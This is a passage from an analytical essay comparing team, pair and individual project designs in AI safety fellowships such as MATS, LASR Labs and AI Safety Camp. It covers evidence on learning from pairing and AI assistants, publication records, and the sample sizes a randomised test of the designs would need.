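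The largest experiment, with 295 professionals, suggests that it depends on experience and difficulty. Senior programmers got no overall benefit from pairing. Junior pairs took 5% longer than junior individuals, and so used about twice the labour, but their solutions were correct 73% more often. The gain was much larger on the more complex of two software systems:

| Junior programmers | Simple system | Complex system |
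|---|---|---|
| Correct when working alone | 63% | 34% |
| Correct when working in a pair | about 83% | about 85% |
| Expected correct solutions if two people work separately | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| Expected correct solutions if the same two work as a pair | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The last two rows apply when people working separately each do a different task. In that case, two juniors should split up for simple jobs and pair up for hard ones. On the complex system, junior pairs did about as well as seniors working alone, who were correct 81% of the time. A fellow who is new to machine learning counts as a junior programmer here, even with a doctorate in physics.

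The experiments scored the code that pairs produced, which doesn't directly measure learning. A pair can produce good code because one partner did all the thinking. To find out what the other partner learned, researchers would have to test each of them alone afterwards.

### Pairing with an AI assistant

A solo fellow can also program with an AI assistant, which is available at any hour and was probably trained on examples of similar errors. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) describes a study in which students who programmed with an AI partner did better than students working alone and were more motivated and less anxious. Students with a human partner felt the strongest sense of collaboration.

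People can finish a task with help without learning to do it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help can improve people's work while their later performance without help stays flat or falls. The results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports one such experiment. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final phase. People asked more often when help was cheap, which is a concern for fellows whose program pays for their AI use. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have done worse partly because they were already struggling.

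Using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. It notes that two people can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if only one has learned the skill behind it. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was doing the work tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite contests. The strongest programmers may use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

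Fellows will have AI agents in their next job too, so they may rarely need to program without one, but they need to recognize when an agent is wrong. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

One fellow who attended MATS in early 2026 ran into this problem when asking Claude to arrange blind reviews of two datasets. The reviewer was supposed to guess which behaviour a dataset showed, but Claude often put the answer in the file name. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a fellow who has never run a blind review may not notice the ones that remain.

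A human partner and an AI assistant can complement each other. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) notes that programming with AI often lacks the mutual engagement and peer support of a human pair, and explores having two people work with one AI. A fellowship team could similarly require each fellow to explain agent-written code to a teammate, without the agent's help, before using the code for a main result.

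### How specialisation gets in the way

A team can usually finish a paper fastest by giving each task to whoever already does it best. The engineer then builds the infrastructure and the strongest writer drafts the paper, so both leave the fellowship with much the same skills they arrived with.

Marcel Mir joined AI Safety Camp soon after finishing a law degree with a thesis on transparency under the EU's AI Act. Mir's team was developing a simple technical way for companies to meet the act's rules on disclosing training data. Mir's role was to apply existing knowledge of copyright, data protection and European markets, according to a comment Mir left on Ellen's fundraiser for the camp. Specialising helped the project, which needed a lawyer, and did not hurt Mir's career, since Mir credits the camp with providing a way into AI governance. But the comment mostly describes using skills Mir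 already had, rather than learning new ones.

A full-time team can easily spare time for members to learn by doing jobs that a teammate could do faster, but a part-time team has to choose those jobs carefully. Suppose an engineer could write a scoring script in 10 hours, and a chemist on the same team would need 25 hours plus 3 hours of the engineer's help. Giving the job to the chemist takes the team 18 extra hours. If all four members take on one such job each, the team spends 72 extra hours. This is less than 4% of the 1,920 hours that a full-time LASR team of four has over 12 weeks, but 14% of the 520 hours that a part-time AI Safety Camp team has.

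Teams can get some of the benefit with less effort. A fellow who reruns a teammate's experiment as a backup has to understand the code, and can also present that experiment at the next mentor meeting. Fellows can also pair on the first version of a hard component and then work separately, which fits the evidence from junior programmers.

Sharing a tool also helps teammates learn from each other. The Cyborgism team's six projects all used the same base model, which continues a text instead of answering like a chatbot. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the team had to learn a different way of prompting it, so what a member discovered on one project could help on the others.

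### Learning to make research decisions

If the main experiment fails in week 4, a solo fellow has to decide whether to fix it, try another or drop the question, and will find out within weeks whether the decision was sensible. On a team, the most confident member may decide for everyone, and the others may never work out what they would have done.

A mentor can also spend the whole meeting on a solo fellow's decisions. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not uncommon. A mentor who talks to four people about one project is less likely to notice that one of them always chooses experiments that can't fail.

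But a solo fellow doesn't necessarily make the important decisions. Lindner preferred most fellows to pick a project from his list, because they could start the technical work sooner and typically got better results. Perez described his projects as a first step into research, where fellows learn to execute well on a well-defined question. Both were more open to ideas from fellows who had already led research projects. Arthur Conmy says in his MATS listing that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A fellow with a mentor like this may get excellent results but little practice in choosing a direction.

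A shared project can leave more room for judgement if the mentor allows time for it. The MATS fellow who had trouble with the blind reviews worked with a teammate, and their stream spent about five of its 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments. At the weekly meeting, the pair sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded, which the fellow found educational and a little soul-crushing. As far as the fellow could tell, most other streams spent no more than two weeks choosing a project. The extra exploration left less time for the final project, so an organiser who wants both good judgement and a finished paper may need to offer an extension.

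On AI Safety Camp teams, the project lead probably gets the most practice. Chris Leong wrote that leading a team broadened the focus of Leong's research from one method of building wise AI advisers to the subject as a whole. Team members suggested ideas Leong would never have considered and found readings Leong would have missed, but Leong had to decide what to do with their suggestions.

Leong also wanted the camp to require a strong explanation of how each project would reduce risk, so that newcomers would learn to think about impact. The organisers already judge proposals on this. Members can learn from a good explanation in a proposal, but they would learn more from having to criticise it. LASR fellows do this with several projects in week 0, before they join a team.

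Teams can give everyone practice by asking for individual predictions. Before a major experiment, each member privately writes down what they expect and what the team should do if they are wrong, and then the members compare notes. The exercise takes about ten minutes and stops the most confident person from doing all the thinking. It also lets each fellow compare their reasoning with three teammates' reasoning, which a solo fellow doesn't get to do.

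### Peers without a joint project

Fellows with individual projects still have people to learn from. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center typically spend 25% of their time, or ten hours a week, collaborating or learning about others' research during the 12-week program. Some also work with more than one mentor.

MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because so much of the program's value comes from daily contact with the cohort and other researchers. The fellow from early 2026 avoided two dead ends by learning in casual conversations at dinner that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. A teammate on the same project might not have known this either. A fellow may learn more about what the rest of the field is doing from thirty people on different projects than from three on the same one.

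Conversation is less useful for building technical skill. An office neighbour can suggest a better library but won't normally read 500 lines of someone else's code. A mentor can sometimes help with this. Erik Jenner, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, offered his MATS fellows occasional joint programming or debugging sessions. Organisers could also have solo fellows swap code for an hour a week, with each trying to reproduce one of the other's results.

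LASR fellows work in teams and also share a London office with researchers from several other organisations, including Apollo Research. Comparing them with a lone researcher at home would therefore exaggerate the value of teammates. Online programs have fewer chance conversations, but pair programming can work about as well remotely as in person, according to research cited in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*.

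Peers are a weaker substitute for teammates in learning to work with others. A solo fellow can practise giving feedback but never has to build on a colleague's messy code or give up a favourite experiment because coauthors think it is a distraction.

### What AI Safety Camp participants gained

Participants interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. Working on a project made safety research feel more real to them, and some discovered that it wasn't for them. Under the camp's older format, teams made most project decisions themselves.

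A 61-year-old novelist with a doctorate in AI replied to the post. He had joined a team designing a role-playing game about AI alignment. He came away feeling he knew much less about the subject than he had thought, which he took as a sign of learning. He also made friends he expected to keep.

In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an organiser mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. Someone who had done both the camp and MATS learned a lot at the camp but found MATS more valuable, which they thought unsurprising because MATS is full-time and in person. This comparison is weak evidence about teams because the two programs differ in so many other ways.

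Arb Research's 2024 assessment, which Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin wrote for the camp's organisers, is more systematic. Yagudin and Gavin Leech, Arb's directors, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the organisers could comment on the report before publication. Leech also appears in the results as an example of a typical researcher who credits the camp with a pivotal role.

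Only 24 past participants replied to the survey. To reduce the bias from who chose to reply, Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all of which ran online.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey | 4 of 24 said the camp was pivotal in starting alignment research, and 8 said it gave them a nudge |
| Survey | The median respondent had since been in contact with 5 people from the camp |
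| Survey | Very few reported bad experiences, which involved project success and team organisation |
| Career tracking | 21 of 101 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it |
| Career tracking | 8 of those 21 plausibly changed career direction after the camp |

From these figures, Holton estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. If the camp did not change the career of anyone who did not answer the survey, the four pivotal cases would be the only ones, or 1.6% of all participants.

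The estimate has no comparison group. People who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, and some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of how many. That comparison would measure the value of attending the camp, but not of having teammates, because everyone who attends joins a team. Entering the field also doesn't prove that someone learned a new skill.

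The lasting contacts are the best evidence here for a social benefit, but they may not depend on joint projects. If teams were about the size they are now, each participant had two to four teammates, fewer than the median of five contacts. Many of these contacts must then have come from elsewhere in the camp, and a fellow working alone in a sociable cohort could make similar ones.

MATS is well placed to study what fellows learn from teammates, because it already runs both individual and paired projects. It could give fellows the same short tests in the first and last weeks, such as finding the bug in an experiment and choosing the best of five research proposals. Fellows would take the tests alone so that nobody could rely on a partner. A mentor willing to supervise both kinds of project could assign fellows to them by lottery, since fellows who choose to work in pairs may differ from those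 who don't.

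## Comparing how much work each design finishes

It is easier to count fellows' papers than to measure what they learn, and several programs publish some record of what their fellows finish. But each program counts something different, and many of the differences between their results have little to do with team size.

### The published records

The figures in the table come from the programs. LASR Labs gave its 2023 and 2024 results in one recruitment notice and its 2025 results in later ones. Anthropic gives a publication rate in its call for new fellows. MATS reported the figure for its extension in a retrospective and the total for the whole program on its application page. Neel Nanda described his fellows' record when he recruited for his stream in August 2025. For AI Safety Camp (AISC), the table counts the papers in the camp's published list of outputs from its tenth edition. ICLR,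 ICML and NeurIPS are the leading machine learning conferences.

| Program and design | Period | Result | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, teams | 2023 | 4 | 5 teams | Paper at a NeurIPS workshop or at ICLR |
| LASR Labs, teams | 2024 | 5 | 5 papers | Paper at a NeurIPS workshop |
| LASR Labs, teams | Spring 2025 cohort | 50% | Number of papers not given | Paper at NeurIPS |
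| LASR Labs, teams | NeurIPS 2025 | 3 | Not given | Paper at the main conference |
| Nanda's MATS stream, pairs | "Recent" fellows, as of August 2025 | All | Not given | Co-first-author paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML |
| MATS extension, design not given | April to July 2024 | 75% | 36 fellows | Paper, post or code |
| MATS, mostly individual | Four years to autumn 2026 | Over 215 | Not given | Research publication |
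| Anthropic Fellows, design unknown | Early 2025 to autumn 2026 | Over 65% | More than 200 fellows | Any published work |
| AI Safety Camp, teams | January to April 2025 | 4 | 27 projects | Paper on the camp's list |

Nine of LASR's ten teams in 2023 and 2024 got a paper accepted, which is an excellent early record. But ten teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every team had the same chance of success, this result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

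The 50% for spring 2025 counts papers at NeurIPS itself, which is harder to get into than a workshop, so the figure doesn't mean that LASR's teams got worse. The other half of the cohort's papers may have become workshop papers or preprints. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, adds that NeurIPS chose one of the cohort's papers for an oral presentation. LASR's latest notice mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025. If all three came from the spring 2025 cohort, that cohort wrote six papers. However, LASR doesn't say whether they did, and an earlier team could have turned its workshop paper into a conference paper.

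At different points in the same post, Nanda wrote that "all recent scholars" had published a co-first-author paper at a top venue, that almost all had, and that the typical one does. He also noted that many of the roughly 30 MATS papers he had supervised were too recent to have finished peer review. Even the weakest claim about publication is impressive, because his four most recent cohorts had 33 fellows.

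MATS reports the extension's peer-reviewed papers inconsistently. In its summary, MATS says 75% of fellows published something and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort. Later it says about 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Both statements could be true if some of those papers appeared outside conferences, but one may be a mistake. MATS also relied partly on two surveys, which only 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows answered. If fellows with a paper were more likely to reply, the true rates are lower.

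The total of 215 publications isn't a completion rate. The summer cohorts of 2025 and 2026 alone had 218 fellows, and MATS ran several other cohorts in those four years, so it has had fewer publications than fellows. That doesn't mean most fellows failed to publish, because a paper by three fellows counts once and the newest fellows have had little time to publish. MATS also reports an h-index of 59, which means 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each. This is good evidence that some of the work is influential, but it doesn't show how many projects fellows abandoned.

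Anthropic's figure is out of a total of more than 200 fellows, and implies that at least 130 have published. But if four fellows share a paper, all four count as published, so the number of papers could be much smaller. The total may also include fellows who are still working on their first project.

### What AI Safety Camp's tenth edition produced

AISC gives outsiders more to check than most programs, because it lists every project with its members and outputs. Sorting the 27 projects by the most substantial item on each list gives:

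| Most substantial output | Projects |
|---|---|
| Paper | 4 |
| Another output, such as a post, report, website or code | 20 |
| Only a lightning talk (a very short presentation) | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 |

One of the four papers tests whether larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with the laws of probability. Another examines how models use punctuation when they process text, and its team had submitted it to the AAAI conference. A third surveys methods for detecting and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model. The last explains a research approach developed by the project's lead, Abram Demski. All four of his team members helped him revise it, but only two became coauthors, so a project can finish a paper without every member becoming a coauthor.

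The 20 other outputs vary widely. One team wrote a series of LessWrong posts about different ways of understanding language models. Another built a template that became part of the official code of Sakana's AI Scientist, an automated research system. But one project lists only slides besides its talk, and another lists a form for people interested in a planned course. The total drops to 18 if slides and sign-up forms don't count as finished work.

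The list can also make a productive project look like a failure. The project with no listed outputs was a two-person campaign that made short videos and spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco. One of the two projects with only a talk listed had tested several ways to stop an AI system from pursuing a flawed goal too hard, and found that the team's own variants beat a common method in both test settings.

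Four of the 27 projects (15%) produced papers. The rate per person is slightly lower, since those four projects had 21 of the 174 team places (12%), counting the few people on two teams twice. One project had 23 members, or 13% of all places, but is only one of the 27 projects. It produced an intermediate report and two interactive tools, but no paper.

Members of some of these teams worked mostly on their own. In a project on the features that language models learn, for example, the American half of the group mainly did individual projects and met weekly to discuss them.

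The share of projects that eventually led to a paper is probably higher than 15%, because some teams were still working when AI Safety Camp posted the list on 5 September 2025, about four months after the program ended. One of those teams planned to publish at least three papers. The camp doesn't appear to have published a similar list for its 11th edition, which ended in April 2026.

### A dispute over one team's labour

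Even people who were there can disagree about how much work went into an output. In January 2024, after the camp's organisers warned that it might have to close, a critic on LessWrong compared a camp team's post on soft optimization with one of the critic's own. The critic's post had taken nine person-weeks, and the critic considered it not quite good enough to publish. The critic thought the team's post was slightly worse in quality and volume, but estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, assuming four people working half-time for 12 weeks and leaving out some help from another researcher.

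A member of the team replied that 12 to 15 person-weeks was more likely, and remembered working about 10 hours a week. Over 12 weeks, four people provide 12 person-weeks if they each work 10 hours a week and 24 if they work 20, so most of the disagreement was about what "part-time" meant. The team used 2.7 times as much labour as the critic on the higher estimate, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much on the lower one. The member also pointed out that the team were beginners who had spent much of their time learning. A weekly record of hours would have shown how much labour the team used, but would not have settled the disagreement about quality.

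The critic had also looked for recent papers from the camp and found only two from 2022 or later, one in a journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. An organiser answered that the camp doesn't push participants towards selective venues and uses papers as a rough check on each edition afterwards. This explains the low count but leaves outsiders without an easy way to judge the work. The organiser suggested reading the posts, but the critic lacked the time and expertise to do this across so many fields, and valued peer review as a basic check that work is new and clearly explained.

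The organiser is right that a project's main benefit may not be a paper. Ellen quotes Ariel Gil, whose work at AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. Gil thinks the EU's forthcoming AI standards would be a lot weaker without it, but a count of papers would leave that project out.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Team size can't fully explain the differences in the first table. Nanda's pairs are at the top and AISC's teams are at the bottom, but LASR's teams are also near the top. The programs also differ in whom they admit, what they pay for, who advises the fellows, and when and how they count finished work.

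Selection alone can produce a large gap in completion rates. Suppose 32 people want to do individual projects. Eight of them each have a 90% chance of finishing a paper, and the other 24 each have a 40% chance. A program that admits all 32 can expect 16.8 papers, a completion rate of 53%. A program that admits only the strongest eight can expect a rate of 90%. Everyone in this example works alone, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from selection and not from working in pairs or teams.

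Nanda's stream has the same proportions, with about 8 places for 32 candidates, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*. He relies on a research sprint that is very similar to the work the chosen candidates will do next, although he can't identify the strongest eight perfectly. AISC leads have only written applications and perhaps an interview to judge candidates by.

Funding gives fellows more time for research and lets them run more experiments. MATS offers fellows in its next cohort $19,200 for 12 weeks, which is $40 an hour for full-time work. Fellows on its technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, according to the MATS announcement for that cohort. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing. After its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp reported that its stipend fund was empty or nearly empty. Its members work part-time, and it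 stopped letting people join two teams because those who did usually ran out of time and dropped one.

AISC's shorter hours don't explain all of the gap between it and LASR. If everyone on the AISC list worked 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, the tenth edition used about 565 person-weeks, or 140 for each paper. LASR's ten teams in 2023 and 2024 used 40 to 53 person-weeks for each accepted paper, assuming those rounds were as long as the current one. But AISC participants also produced 20 other outputs, and many of their projects weren't meant to produce a paper, whereas LASR designs its whole program around producing one.

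Mentors affect the results too. Nanda's fellows work in pairs, and he has supervised dozens of papers. Comparing his pairs with solo fellows under other mentors therefore can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of his experience.

Some programs also count work that fellows finish long after the program ends. Nearly all the fellows in the 2024 MATS extension said they wanted to continue because they had only begun to build momentum in the 10-week main program and were far from having strong results to publish. Many added that the extension is often the only time when fellows produce work that outsiders can evaluate. A typical conference paper might need 20 to 28 person-weeks, which is more than one fellow can put in during the main program. The extension lasted about 16 weeks, so a fellow who worked full-time through both phases put in about 26 person-weeks.

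The 75% publication rate therefore applies to fellows who had extra time. MATS had also put them through a second selection, accepting 36 of the 50 who applied for the extension, based partly on their research plans and their mentors' support. Fellows whose projects had failed by week 10 probably weren't among the 36.

Pairs and teams get extra time too. Nanda's fellows often take another 3 to 12 months to finish their paper, and sometimes write a second one. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in the Anthropic-led megastream frequently receive funding and mentoring after the program to complete their project, which usually leads to a first-author or co-first-author paper. An organiser whose fellows must all leave in week 12 shouldn't expect the same results.

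Finally, a workshop paper is usually a smaller achievement than a conference paper. The University of Central Florida (UCF, 2025) describes the NeurIPS workshops as a less formal setting for exchanging ideas, in contrast to the refereed papers of the main conference. AI-Native Academia, a workshop at NeurIPS 2026, accepts papers as short as four pages and planned to announce its decisions a month after the deadline. Its papers are non-archival, which means they don't count as formal publications, so authors can usually submit the same work to a conference later. A workshop is a sensible first target for a 12-week project, but LASR's five out of five in 2024 isn't equivalent to five papers at the main NeurIPS conference.

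The most useful comparison in these records is between LASR's teams and the MATS fellows who wanted more time. Nearly all of LASR's early teams got a paper accepted, while many MATS fellows were far from a publishable result after 10 weeks. The obvious explanation is that more labour went into each LASR paper. A full-time team probably has a better chance than one person of finishing a paper by a fixed date, but this comparison doesn't show whether several people finish more papers as a team than they would separately.

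### Twelve fellows and three ways to count

An organiser with 12 full-time fellows could form three teams of four, six pairs or twelve individual projects. Suppose that 90% of teams, 70% of pairs and 40% of individuals finish a paper. I invented these rates, but it is plausible that projects with more people are more likely to finish one. Suppose also that every project gets one hour of mentoring a week for 12 weeks.

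| Measure | Three teams of four | Six pairs | Twelve individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that finish a paper | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Expected papers | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Expected fellows with a paper | 10.8 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Mentor hours per paper | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Fellows working individually produce the most papers, even though most of these fellows don't finish one. Teams produce the fewest papers, but they leave more than twice as many fellows with a paper to show employers as individual projects do. Pairs come second on every measure, so they are a reasonable compromise for an organiser who cares about both papers and careers.

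A funder who wants as many results as possible might prefer individual projects, while an applicant who mainly wants a publication should prefer a team. A program with few mentors should also prefer teams, because a team paper takes less than half as much of a mentor's time as an individual one. The organiser has to choose the measure before looking at the numbers, or they will be tempted to choose whichever one favours the current design.

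The pattern doesn't depend much on the invented rates. With 12 fellows in groups of *n* and a completion rate of *p*, the expected number of papers is 12*p*/*n* and the expected number of fellows with a paper is 12*p*. A team of four therefore has to be four times as likely to finish as an individual to match the number of papers. Since no completion rate can exceed 100%, teams of four can't produce more papers than individuals if more than a quarter of individuals finish. But teams leave more fellows with a paper whenever their completion rate is higher than that of individuals. Dividing each paper's credit among the fellows who wrote it would give the same ranking as counting papers.

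These sums count every paper equally, but a team with 48 person-weeks should be able to attempt something more ambitious than one person with 12. If a team's paper is worth twice as much as an individual's, the three teams produce the equivalent of 5.4 individual papers, which is more than the twelve individuals produce. The two designs are equal when a team's paper is worth about 1.8 times as much. An organiser can't judge the papers' worth by counting them, so somebody has to read them.

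The designs also differ in how failures are spread across fellows, which averages don't show. With three teams, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails, which would leave four or more fellows without a paper. Several failures are almost certain with twelve individual projects, but each affects only one fellow.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare designs within one program, so that everyone has passed the same selection and receives the same support. It would also assign the designs at random, so that fellows' own choices can't explain the result. For teams of four, the test could work like this:

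1. Staff sort the fellows into groups of five with similar interests and experience.
2. A lottery picks one person from each group to do an individual project. The other four become a team.
3. The same mentor advises both projects, and each project chooses a question that suits its size.
4. Fellows and mentors record their hours every week.
5. Twelve months after the start, staff collect whatever each project has made public.
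6. Outside researchers rate the outputs without knowing who wrote them or how many fellows were involved.

Staff would have to decide before the lottery what counts as finished, or they might later judge posts from one design more leniently than posts from the other. They should also analyse each fellow under the design the lottery assigned. If a solo fellow gets stuck and joins another project, the individual project should still count as unfinished. Leaving out such failures would make individual projects look more successful than they were.

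Mentor time is harder to make fair. If each project gets one hour a week, a solo fellow gets four times as much attention as each member of a four-person team. If each fellow gets an hour, the team's project gets four hours a week and the solo project gets one. The best choice is the arrangement the program would use in practice, because the test is meant to inform the program's decision.

The raters should see copies without names, acknowledgements or contribution statements. They could score how important the question is, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and how clear the writing is. They will sometimes guess the design anyway, because a paper with eight large experiments probably had several authors. Having two raters score each paper would at least show how much the scores depend on taste.

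Such a test would need many projects. To compare two completion rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula for the number of projects in each design is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. For rates of 50% and 75%, the formula gives 58 projects per design. With teams of four, that requires 290 fellows, 232 in teams and 58 working alone.

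| True completion rates | Projects per design | Fellows needed, individuals against teams of four | Fellows needed, individuals against pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 90% | 14 | 70 | 42 |
| 50% and 75% | 58 | 290 | 174 |
| 60% and 75% | 152 | 760 | 456 |

A single large cohort would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example of 12 fellows, but detecting a more modest difference would take years. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, so a test with 290 fellows would take three cohorts of that size even if everyone took part. LASR had five teams a year in 2023 and 2024, and at that rate would need 12 years to form 58 teams. Comparing pairs with individuals is more practical, because the 174 fellows needed would fit into two MATS cohorts. Programs could also pool their results, as long as each ran its own lottery and used the same definition of finished work.

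An easier first step would be to trace what happened to existing projects. MATS has published the titles and fellows of its summer 2025 posters, so anyone could search for the papers that followed. The three research tracks with shared posters had 14 shared projects and 32 individual ones. If 75% of the shared projects and 50% of the individual ones had led to a paper, a comparison this small would have only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Mentors and fellows also chose these designs themselves, so any difference might not be due to the design. But the search would give organisers an estimate of how often individual projects at MATS become papers, a figure MATS doesn't appear to have published.
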